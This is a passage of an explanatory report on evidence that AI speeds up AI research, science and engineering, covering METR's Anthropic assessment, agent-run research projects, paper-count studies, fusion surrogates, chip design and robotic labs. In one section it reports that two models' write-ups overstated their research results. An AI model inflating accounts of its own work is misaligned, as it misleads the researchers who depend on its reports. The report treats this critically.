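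Anthropic's own models did much of the rating behind the index. They can rate far more work than people could read, but a model may overlook the same faults when it rates work as when it does the work. The index also counts a whole task as "led" once Claude does most of it, so a modest improvement across many tasks near that threshold could raise the index steeply while speeding up research only slightly.

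Volumes of code raise a similar problem. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions this implies coding agents have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. The reasoning resembles the model of research tasks, in which eight times as much code doubles progress if coding is a third of research and θ is 0, because the cube root of eight is two.

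Kwa's argument assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion. One reason to doubt the assumption is a March 2026 finding, included in METR's *Notes*, that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that passed a standard programming benchmark's automated tests. Anthropic's engineers review what they merge, but agents also make it easy to write code that nobody would earlier have thought worth writing.

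### Agent activity and model progress

The output of an AI company's research is better models. Agent time and spending are inputs, and code and completed tasks are intermediate products. Companies track how much their models improve by combining many benchmark scores into a single capability index. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on the company's internal index since August 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best models in the industry have gained 14 points a year on its own index since late 2024.

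OpenAI's index and Epoch AI's are not equivalent, because OpenAI's includes tests that the company developed itself and the two trends begin at different dates. Epoch AI's industry trend also includes OpenAI's models, so any acceleration at OpenAI also raises the trend it is compared with. If the indexes were equivalent, OpenAI would be improving about 17% faster than the industry trend, while its researchers' use of agents grew elevenfold in a few months.

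Comparing either trend with agent use is even harder. Most of the growth in agent use came after May 2026, too late to have much effect on a trend that starts in August 2025. A model also reflects research done in the months before its release, so agents' work in October will appear mostly in later models. And no one knows how much research it takes to gain a point on the index. If each point requires more effort than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for chip density, then even a steady 14 points a year may depend on growing help from agents.

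Anthropic let METR researchers spend about 11 weeks with its internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interview around 15 of its staff. The resulting report is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its main estimate, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved on the company's capability index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is a doubling, though it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

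Anthropic had published a speedup figure of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher number to newer models that the public cannot yet use. Anyone who looks only at released models will therefore see an acceleration late.

A faster trend does not by itself show that AI caused the acceleration. Epoch AI had earlier found that progress sped up on three of four capability measures around the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Scores for these models rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* raised another possibility, that an unusually large increase in training compute caused the jump in ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

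METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. According to Infobae, METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, but stresses how uncertain that number is. If the rate of progress rose by 90% and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

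The table sets these figures side by side.

| Kind of measure | What it counts | Change | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Agent time per OpenAI researcher | 11 times the level of May 2026 | Infobae |
| Input | Daily agent use of the median OpenAI researcher, at list prices | From over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October | OpenAI |
| Process | Code merged per day at Anthropic | 8 times the level of 2021–2024 | Kwa |
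| Process | Unaided success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI | From 23% in March to 46% in October | OpenAI |
| Output | Growth of Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | thezvi |
| Output | Growth of OpenAI's capability index | 16.4 points a year, against Epoch AI's 14 for the industry | TechRadar |

Outputs have grown much less than inputs, as one would expect from Amdahl's law. OpenAI expects its progress to lag behind its activity figures, with computing power as one of the bottlenecks. In August its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person, but the company's computing power had also grown, so agents don't account for the whole increase. Researchers also tend to use cheap agents for less valuable work. A researcher with only one assistant would give it the most important job, while an eighth agent may be checking something that hardly matters.

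Employees' estimates of their own productivity are even further from measured output. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had said about a previous model a few months earlier. Infobae notes that METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person does not mean an equal speedup for the company. Becker and colleagues' trial is another reason for caution, since developers in it were wrong even about the direction of the effect.

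Asking about trade-offs may produce more careful answers. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If research output were proportional to headcount and the alternative were no agents at all, that answer would imply that the agents multiply output by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. This happens to match the figure derived from METR's estimates for Anthropic. Both figures are rough and concern different companies, but they suggest a gain much closer to twofold than twelvefold.

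Even the doubling at Anthropic applies to what METR calls well-specified tasks. A capability index consists of tests with easily checked answers, and METR warns that it may exaggerate real improvement. The index may also exaggerate the acceleration if progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index, met the standard that Epoch AI sets for employees.

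Outsiders cannot fully check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes checking harder, but argued in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speedup would help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that a risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration, so the missing evidence does not obviously point to a smaller effect.

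### Whole research projects

Faster coding and monitoring do not show whether agents could do a research project from beginning to end. Epoch AI tested this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), using a recent technique in which an AI learns from its own past mistakes. It asked models that had never seen the paper describing the technique to find a method of their own that improved results as much. The models could run experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time.

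The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the task. They had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

A single technique is a small sample, and Fable 5's score may reflect deliberate limits on the model. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) mention in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that Anthropic limited its abilities in advanced AI research, so they used the older Claude Opus 4.8 for their own study and later repeated part of it with GPT-5.6 Sol.

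Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was how the "personas" that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it has seen before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and additional computing power for experiments. Kirgis and colleagues asked the original researchers to grade the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

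The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computing jobs, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished manuscripts. Humans only fixed one software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

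Even so, the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, and the conclusions went beyond the evidence. One agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none worked and concluded that no such signal could work.

The reviewers thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to the ones they had started with themselves. But the agents tested those hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them at the first failure and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It refined that approach from then on and never started over, though by the end it had used little more than a third of its AI budget.

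More feedback made the papers more careful but no more interesting. The agents asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it spent its AI budget in just over two of the six days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly.

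The study covers only two papers. Its graders knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Six days is far less time than the original researchers took, although neither Opus agent used up its budget. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They disclose this and have released the reviews and much of the underlying record so that others can disagree.

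Agents have beaten human experts on other AI research problems, such as training a small language model in the shortest time. Those problems come with a score, so an agent can tell after each attempt whether it has improved. The two rejected projects had no such score, so the agents had to judge whether an idea deserved another week. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading AI companies is this open-ended. If most of that work consists of raising well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they still cannot write a good paper alone. If progress depends mainly on choosing new directions, the companies will need human judgement to choose them, however many agents they run.

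## What AI has done to the output of scientists

Most scientists work outside AI companies, and no capability index tracks their progress. But they publish papers, so most large studies of AI's effect on science count papers and their citations.

### Forty-one million papers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* in January 2026, is the largest of these studies. It covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods themselves.

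Hao and colleagues trained a language model called BERT to identify papers that used AI from their titles and abstracts, because there were too many to read. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, used it to find more venues that publish AI work, and then trained it again on papers from those venues. Twelve experts labelled a sample of 1,320 papers to test the model. It scored 0.875 against their labels, where 1 would mean that it found every AI paper and flagged no others.

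The model flagged about 311,000 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used methods much older than chatbots, such as support vector machines (which sort data into classes) and neural networks that recognise images. The results therefore describe decades of machine learning far more than today's agents.

Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 for others. Teams on papers that used AI were smaller, averaging 5.6 people instead of 6.9, and about two thirds of the difference was due to having fewer junior scientists.

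The results were less favourable for science as a whole, because AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a point in a mathematical space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then drew random batches of papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63% less than batches of other papers. Scientists tended to use AI where there was plenty of data to analyse, and a topic's popularity and funding hardly explained where they used it.

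Hao and colleagues also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers citing the same non-AI paper. They interpret this to mean that scientists are engaging less with each other, crowding around a few popular results without building on one another's work.

Neither figure means that science has shrunk by that much. The 4.63% compares AI papers with other papers, and AI papers are less than 1% of the total. Some of the closeness may also come from shared vocabulary, since two papers that describe a neural network will look alike even if one is about rocks and the other about tumours. The 22% could also have an innocent explanation, since a geologist and a cancer researcher who borrow the same AI method have little reason to cite each other. Hao and colleagues did find that the papers citing an AI paper covered a slightly wider range of topics than those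 citing other papers.

### How much is selection?

AI almost certainly does not account for all of the threefold difference in output. Productive scientists may adopt new tools first, and they often have more money, data and collaborators. Projects that suit AI also tend to be computational, so they may need fewer people and less laboratory time even without AI.

The definition of an AI user adds a further bias. In their career data, Hao and colleagues class scientists as AI users if they have published an AI-assisted paper, so scientists who write more papers are more likely to qualify. This would make AI users look more productive even if AI had no effect on output. Suppose half of scientists wrote one paper each, the other half wrote nine, and every paper had the same small chance of involving AI. Then 90% of the AI users would come from the prolific half, and AI users would average 8.2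 papers while everyone else averaged about 5, a gap of more than 60%.

Hao and colleagues compared scientists whose early careers were similar and still found that AI users had an advantage. This comparison removes some of the selection bias but cannot account for differences that arise later, such as a move to a richer laboratory. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

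### Preprints before and after ChatGPT

Following the same scientists over time gives a better comparison. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues did this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), using 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared how often particular words appeared in the originals and the rewrites. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first preprint whose abstract resembled the rewrites.

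After adopting AI, authors posted 36% more manuscripts on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), 53% more on bioRxiv (biology) and 60% more on SSRN (mainly social science and law), relative to similar authors who had not. The increase was largest for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, reaching 89% on bioRxiv. For researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%. This suggests that much of the gain came from faster writing in English, which had taken some scientists far longer than others.

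Polished prose also stopped being a sign of good research. Kusumegi and colleagues scored the complexity of papers' writing by sentence length and syllables per word. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. Editors are therefore losing a quick way to sort papers while receiving more of them.

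After adopting AI, authors cited more books and somewhat newer papers, and the works they cited were no more famous than before. This seems to conflict with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues describe, but both findings can be true, because a scientist can read more widely while still choosing a topic with plenty of data.

The size of the increase in manuscripts is in dispute. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the method of dating adoption can produce a rise from nothing. If the detector flags each paper with probability p, then the chance that it flags at least one of the n papers an author posts in a month is

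1 − (1 − p)^n

Authors are therefore more likely to "adopt" AI in a busy month. The month before adoption cannot contain a flagged paper, so it tends to have fewer papers than usual. If papers arrive at random around a steady average, output in that month is lower than normal by a fraction p, and a return to normal looks like a rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If p is 20%, the output of an author whose habits have not changed appears to rise by 25%.

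Renault and colleagues then repeated the original analysis with a meaningless detector that flagged any abstract containing "data", "paper" or "find". Output seemed to rise by about 45%, compared with 43% for their reconstruction of the real detector. When they flagged papers at random, output still seemed to rise by about 35%.

Replying in *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but argue that it is too small to explain the whole rise. They point out that the meaningless flags also pick out many real AI users, because prolific authors trigger both those flags and the AI flags. Some of their new estimates could not result from the bias, and others subtract it. The ranges below reflect a looser and a stricter threshold for detecting AI.

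| Comparison | Increase in papers |
|---|---|
| Original estimates, across the three archives | 36% to 60% |
| Real detector compared with random flags at the same rate | About 13% to 20% |
| Authors flagged in 2023, first half of 2024 compared with first half of 2022 | 17% to 25% |
| Adopters compared with a group that includes future adopters | About 7% |

The third comparison has no control group, so it would include any general growth in submissions between 2022 and 2024. The last probably understates the association, since some people in the comparison group soon began using AI. An increase of roughly 7% to 25% is therefore more credible than the original figures. Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that any of their estimates are causal. The data end in June 2024, before agents could carry out a long analysis, so they mostly concern AI help with writing.

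### Which stages of research AI helps

Writing comes at the end of a project. In *AI in Science* (2026), Agrawal, McHale and Oettl divide the work before it into four stages: raising a question, finding an idea that might answer it, designing something to test, and testing it. They express research productivity as a product:

research productivity = α × β × γ × δ

Here α is the chance that a team comes up with a question in a given period, β measures how well it finds promising combinations of existing ideas, γ is the chance that any one test succeeds, and δ is the number of tests a scientist can run per period.

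Their example is the search for a small molecule that binds to a faulty protein. If one candidate in 1,000 works, a team should expect to run about 1,000 tests. If an AI model proposes better candidates and one in ten works, the team should expect to run about ten. Each test takes as long as before, but the team runs about 990 fewer.

This formula gives much larger gains than Benjamin Jones's model with θ = −1, because a hundredfold gain at one stage raises the whole product a hundredfold. That is reasonable where better designs replace slow tests. But the formula treats a successful test as the end of the project, whereas a molecule that binds to its target still has to go through years of trials.

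AI has so far helped most at the design stage. Agrawal and colleagues cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, on the three conditions a problem must meet for AI to help in this way. It must have too many possible answers to try them all, a clear measure of success, and enough real or simulated data to train a model. Predicting the shapes of proteins met all three. So do many problems in biology and medicine, where there are large collections of genetic sequences and screening results. Researchers at McMaster University and MIT, for example, used AI to screen chemical compounds and found abaucin, a potential antibiotic against a dangerous hospital bacterium.

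Theoretical physics meets the conditions less often. New theories have often started from an anomaly, an observation that existing theory cannot explain, and physicists have few of these. An AI model can't learn the pattern behind observations that nobody has made. In experimental physics, by contrast, particle colliders produce far more data than people could examine, and AI already helps to filter it.

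AI can sometimes find anomalies or patterns where data are plentiful. Agrawal and colleagues describe a study of judges deciding whether to hold defendants in jail before trial. An algorithm altered defendants' photographs to make release more likely, and people who were asked what had changed said the faces looked better groomed and fuller. Researchers had not thought of facial fullness, so this gave them a new hypothesis to test.

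More designs can also mean more work at the next stage. Cavalli (2024), which Agrawal and colleagues cite, found that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. In materials science, Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to search for materials that could capture carbon dioxide from the air. Critics said the leading candidates did not bind the gas well. The team replied that it had been testing a method and had not claimed to have found the final materials.

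The weakest part of Agrawal and colleagues' argument is the assumption that human judgement will remain necessary at every stage for about a decade. They expected mathematicians to supply the intuition behind difficult proofs, for instance, but general-purpose models have since settled well-known open problems.

### Thirty-six manuscripts in three months

In *Vibe physics* (2026), Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Anthropic's Claude through one calculation in theoretical physics, much as he would supervise a graduate student. They produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year, after 110 drafts. NDTV Profit reports that he had to correct Claude's writing and steer it away from dead ends.

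That summer he looked instead for problems that suited the model. Scientists in different fields often need the same mathematics without knowing it. For example, physicists have developed ways to simplify Feynman integrals, which they use to predict the results of particle collisions, and the same methods work on integrals that biologists use to compare possible evolutionary trees. Few people know both fields, but a language model has been trained on the literature of both.

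*BootLoops* (Schwartz, 2026) presents a collection of programs that lets Claude carry such methods from one field to another. Claude plans each calculation, runs the programs and writes new ones where none exist. The programs compute every number, so Claude doesn't supply any from memory. The collection is new in bringing together methods that, as Schwartz acknowledges, already existed individually.

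He used these tools to solve 30 difficult integrals in particle physics, 15 of them for the first time. According to NDTV Profit, the wider project led to 36 manuscripts in 18 fields within three months. One analysed 5.7 billion pairs of human genetic mutations, and another compiled patterns of word stress in 6,072 languages. UA.News' *BootLoops helped prepare 36 scientific preprints* describes a third, which proposes a more exact way to rate health insurance plans in Medicare, the US programme for older people.

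*Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz's account on Anthropic's website, says that many of the connections were technically correct but scientifically unremarkable at first. An ecologist warned him that one finding would probably "be met with a shrug", then helped him turn it into a better model. NDTV Profit's *If Claude Can Do The Technical Work, What Should Scientists Learn?* reports that this meant reframing the question itself.

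The case partly supports the idea that AI can ease the burden of knowledge. Claude supplied the methods, but people in each field still had to say which results mattered. Schwartz admits that he can judge Claude's claims in physics but tends to just agree with them in other fields. His project therefore needed a specialist for each new field, and the specialists' time may limit how many good papers such a project can produce.

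It is also a single case, and Schwartz was an unusually skilled user and a visiting researcher at Anthropic. The manuscripts are preprints, and it is too early to know how many will influence their fields. Schwartz also chose problems because AI could solve them, much as the scientists studied by Hao and colleagues moved towards topics with plenty of data.

### Why measures of productivity disagree

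Thirty-six manuscripts are an extraordinary number of papers, but they do not necessarily represent extraordinary progress. Castellacci and colleagues list five measures of scientific productivity and observe that they do not rise and fall together. The table adds the economists' measure from Bloom and colleagues.

| Measure | What it counts | What the evidence shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
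| Task speed | Time or output on one research task | Clear gains in writing and coding | Other tasks may hold up the project |
| Papers | Papers per researcher | Higher among AI users | A paper may add very little |
| Citations | Attention from other researchers | Higher for AI-assisted work | Attention is limited |
| Novelty and disruption | Whether work departs from, or displaces, earlier work | No comparable gain | Disruption takes years to show |
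| Breakthroughs | Major advances | Slower growth than in papers | Rare and hard to define |
| Research productivity | Percentage growth in a technology per researcher | Long decline in many fields | Depends on measuring progress in percentages |

Some of the disagreement comes from bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law would predict. Faster writing has a limited effect on the number of papers and an even smaller one on technology, because most papers lead to no new product. Critics of AI in science call the result a "production-progress gap".

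Readers have limited time, so scientists who use AI may gain citations partly at the expense of those who don't. If all scientists used AI, this advantage would disappear, even if science had become much faster. Comparing individual scientists can therefore greatly overstate or understate AI's effect on a whole field.

The measures also cover different periods. Castellacci and colleagues cite studies from 2011, 2020 and 2023 as evidence for the lack of gains in disruption and breakthroughs. These studies document a long-standing problem but contain little or no evidence about language models, so they can't show whether recent AI has eased the problem. Disruption also depends on how later papers cite a work, so nobody will be able to measure it for this year's papers for some time.

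Quality is easier to check quickly, at least crudely. Castellacci and colleagues cite an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers that found one invented reference for every 277 papers in early 2026, up from one for every 2,828 in 2023. The audit does not show that the findings in those papers are wrong, but invented references give readers and reviewers more to check, and a count of papers per author leaves out that extra work.

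These studies count papers but don't measure how long projects take, which is their largest gap as evidence on the pace of research. A scientist who posts 20% more papers may be finishing each one sooner, running more projects at once or dividing the same work into smaller papers. Only the first shortens lead time, and a preprint's date shows when a project ended but not when it began.

Schwartz finished his project in two weeks instead of a year, which is a striking reduction in lead time. But the project consisted almost entirely of calculation and writing, with no physical steps to wait for.

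## Design, simulation and laboratory testing

Schwartz's project didn't involve building anything, but most engineers have to propose a design, simulate it, build a version, test it and revise the design, repeating the loop until the product works well enough. AI can speed up individual steps of this loop. It can also predict results well enough that engineers need fewer physical tests, which can save much more time.

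Suppose a team needs 20 cycles to perfect a new valve, and each cycle takes two weeks of design and six weeks of building and testing.

| Change | Cycles | Design per cycle | Testing per cycle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 160 weeks |
| Faster design | 20 | 1 working day | 6 weeks | 124 weeks |
| Fewer cycles | 8 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | 64 weeks |
| Both | 8 | 1 working day | 6 weeks | About 50 weeks |

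Faster design saves 36 weeks. Running fewer cycles saves 96 weeks, even if design stays slow, because each avoided cycle also removes six weeks of testing. Faster design alone cannot bring the total below 120 weeks, because the team spends that long on tests.

Accurately predicting how a new design will perform is harder than drafting it quickly, though. If a model's prediction is wrong, the team builds something that fails and has to design, build and test again.

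### Surrogate models

Simulations already replace many physical tests, but the most accurate ones can take weeks to run. A surrogate model is a neural network trained to approximate a slow simulation. Engineers run the simulation many times with different settings, train the network on the results, and use it to estimate results for settings they have not simulated.

Fusion researchers use surrogates heavily because they have few machines to experiment on and plasma, the hot, electrically charged gas inside a reactor, is slow to simulate. *Deep-Learning based surrogate models for plasma exhaust simulations* (Dasbach, Brezinsek and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate for the edge of the plasma, where heat escapes towards the reactor wall. It takes eight numbers, including the size of the machine, its magnetic field, the heating power and the amount of gas injected, and predicts the temperature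 at 5,200 points across the plasma's edge.

Of the 10,240 simulations started to train and test the network, about 30% broke down and gave no result. The network's typical error at the wall was 11% to 12% in the conditions that matter most for a reactor. The network then made predictions for 40,000 combinations of gas flows for JET, a large European fusion machine, nearly four times the number of simulations started.

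The network also reproduced the weaknesses of its training data. Dasbach and colleagues had simplified the physics of the gas to make thousands of simulations practical to run. The network's predictions matched experiments at JET fairly well at moderate densities, but at higher densities it underestimated by a factor of almost ten how much nitrogen operators needed to add to cool the exhaust. A reactor designed using that figure would have had too little protection for its walls.

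Small errors can also grow when engineers use the output in a further calculation. Heat flow depends on temperature differences between neighbouring points, and in very hot plasma these differences were smaller than the network's errors. The peak heat on the wall calculated from the network's temperatures was typically wrong by 310%. Dasbach and colleagues largely fixed this by starting the original simulator from the network's answer, which reduced the typical error to about 5%. The simulator then needed 1,000 steps instead of the 100,000 to a million needed from scratch, so the combined method was still 100 to 1,000 times faster than a full simulation.

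A surrogate saves time only if engineers use it enough to make up for the time spent training it. *Machine learning surrogates for multi-geometry EDGE2D-EIRENE studies of MAST Upgrade* (Holt, Zanisi and colleagues, 2026) used 23,379 completed simulations for one British machine. That effort can be worthwhile when a project tests many variations on a familiar design. A radically new design may have no suitable training data, so surrogates help broad projects more than ambitious ones.

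When training a large surrogate isn't worthwhile, engineers can build a small one during the search. *Accelerating integrated modeling with surrogate-based optimization* (Rodriguez-Fernandez, Howard et al., 2026) describes a program that runs a few computationally intensive simulations, fits a statistical model to them and uses that model to choose the next simulation. With detailed turbulence simulations, it often finds a steady state of the plasma in ten evaluations or fewer. Each evaluation takes as long as before, so the program saves time only by needing fewer of them.

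When a surrogate model makes one step of a calculation nearly instant, the other steps still take time. SPARC is an experimental fusion machine developed by Commonwealth Fusion Systems. Calculating the heat on its wall includes finding which surfaces lie in shadow. In a 2024 presentation, *Shadow Masks Predictions in SPARC Tokamak Plasma-Facing Components*, Corona, Churchill and colleagues used a neural network to do this step in milliseconds. The whole calculation fell from 45 minutes to 90 seconds, a 30-fold speedup, and most of the remaining time went on reading and writing files and other overhead.

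The resulting heat maps fitted poorly in eight of 186 test cases. Corona, Churchill and colleagues point out in *Generalizing Shadow Mask Predictions for SPARC Plasma-Facing Components Using Machine Learning* that a wrong prediction could lead to melted components. The network also works only for the wall parts and shapes in its training data.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *How NVIDIA AI and simulation libraries and Siemens tools can accelerate fusion* promises much larger gains, with surrogates running millions of times faster than simulations that take weeks. That speedup is for a single calculation, and we can't infer from it how much sooner SPARC will operate, because the company also has to build the machine.

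### AI-designed chips

Chip design suits AI because software can measure a circuit's size, speed and power use before anyone manufactures it. An AI system can therefore test thousands of changes, using the results of each to choose the next. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* reports that this method arranges the blocks of a chip in hours, a task that takes people weeks or months.

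An even larger saving comes from Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, described the company's methods at a conference in March 2026, according to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*. Nvidia has to redraw a library of 2,500 to 3,000 small standard circuits each time it moves to a new manufacturing process. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* reports that this used to take eight engineers about ten months, and an AI system now does it overnight on one processor.

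Redrawing the library faster will not necessarily bring out Nvidia's next chip ten months sooner, because engineers can do it while colleagues work on other parts of the chip. The task may not have been on the critical path. Dally called verification, or checking that a design does what it should, the "long pole" in the schedule. Nvidia uses AI for verification too, but still has to emulate its designs and run experiments on them.

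Agents can now carry a simple chip through the whole design process. In *Design Conductor* (2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin gave an agent a 219-word description of a processor. In 12 hours it produced several versions, wrote tests, corrected errors and drew a layout detailed enough to send to a factory. The paper compares the result to a low-power Intel laptop processor from 2011. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) acknowledges that the agent needed a very precise specification and reasoned poorly about the chip's overall structure. The newer version of the agent took 80 hours to design a more complex chip for running AI models.

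These experiments end with a computer file. If engineers find a fault after manufacture, they may need new masks (the stencils that print circuits onto silicon) and another production run. An agent that works overnight can still cause months of delay if it misses an error.

The best-documented whole project is Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models that OpenAI (2026) developed with the chipmaker Broadcom. OpenAI reports that the chip went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. According to Tom's Hardware, designing such a chip from scratch typically takes 18 to 24 months. The nine months exclude work done before and after, so the whole project took longer. The dates below come from Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, from OpenAI's conference slides as reported by ServeTheHome (2026), and from OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results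 show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026).

| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team and begins design work |
| Late 2024 | Concept for the chip's architecture |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| Early 2026 | The chip runs its first AI models |
| August 2026 | Engineering samples exist, and production tests continue |
| End of 2026 | Planned first use in data centres |
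| 2027 | Production increases, with most chips due late in the year |

By this timeline, tape-out came about 16 months after the project began, and first use was due after about 30. AI accounts for only part of the speed. *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026) describes an interview in which OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said that engineers had AI search for better settings for components they had already optimised. This made the components smaller and saved weeks. Even if "weeks" meant two months, the saving would be about 7% of the 30 months.

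In its August account, OpenAI gives AI more credit, including for shorter rounds of design, measurement and verification. Tom's Hardware offers another explanation for the speed: Broadcom reuses much of its circuitry from one customer's chip to the next. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so there is no way to separate these causes.

AI probably helped more with the software that came afterwards. OpenAI's team used its coding agent to get three open-weight models (models that anyone can download) running well on Jalapeño within two months, though the original plan had not included them. By August, a revised version of the chip with about 25% more performance per watt was already in the factory.

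### Automated laboratories

In an automated laboratory, robots mix the samples, move them between instruments and record the measurements. An AI model connected to the robots can choose each round of experiments based on the results of the previous one.

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted to reduce the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of ingredients taken from broken-up cells. GPT-5 proposed recipes, and a program rejected any that the robots could not make. The robots prepared the rest, left them to react for about 20 hours, measured the protein produced and returned the results to GPT-5.

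After six rounds in six months, the best recipe made a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. The laboratory had tested 29,527 different recipes according to Smith and colleagues, or more than 36,000 according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026).

The cost reduction is real, but it is hard to tell how much of it came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, just after the team had made several changes at once. GPT-5 had gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record. The scientists had also changed the DNA and improved how they prepared the cell extract, and these two ingredients made up over 90% of the earlier recipe's cost.

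It is also unclear how much time the system saved, because no human team ran the same search for comparison. Six rounds of 20-hour reactions would take only five days if each round needed one batch. Much of the other work in those six months was practical, and a faster GPT-5 would have shortened little of it. People prepared and loaded the chemicals, found suppliers for ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, and reformulated solutions that were forming solid particles or that the robots could not dispense accurately.

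Small-scale robotic tests can also give misleading results. The cheapest recipe produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre in test tubes but only 0.29 in the tiny wells of the robots' plates, probably because less oxygen reached the mixture. OpenAI notes that the experiment covered one protein and one production system, so the same recipe may not work with others.

Most automated laboratories have an even narrower range. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* that such systems mostly handle a single goal and a simple, well-defined procedure, such as making a chemical or testing a catalyst. Their own laboratory in Shanghai can make, copy and sequence DNA and RNA for several users at once. These tasks are more varied, but all of them are standard laboratory procedures.

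### Materials, and a discredited study

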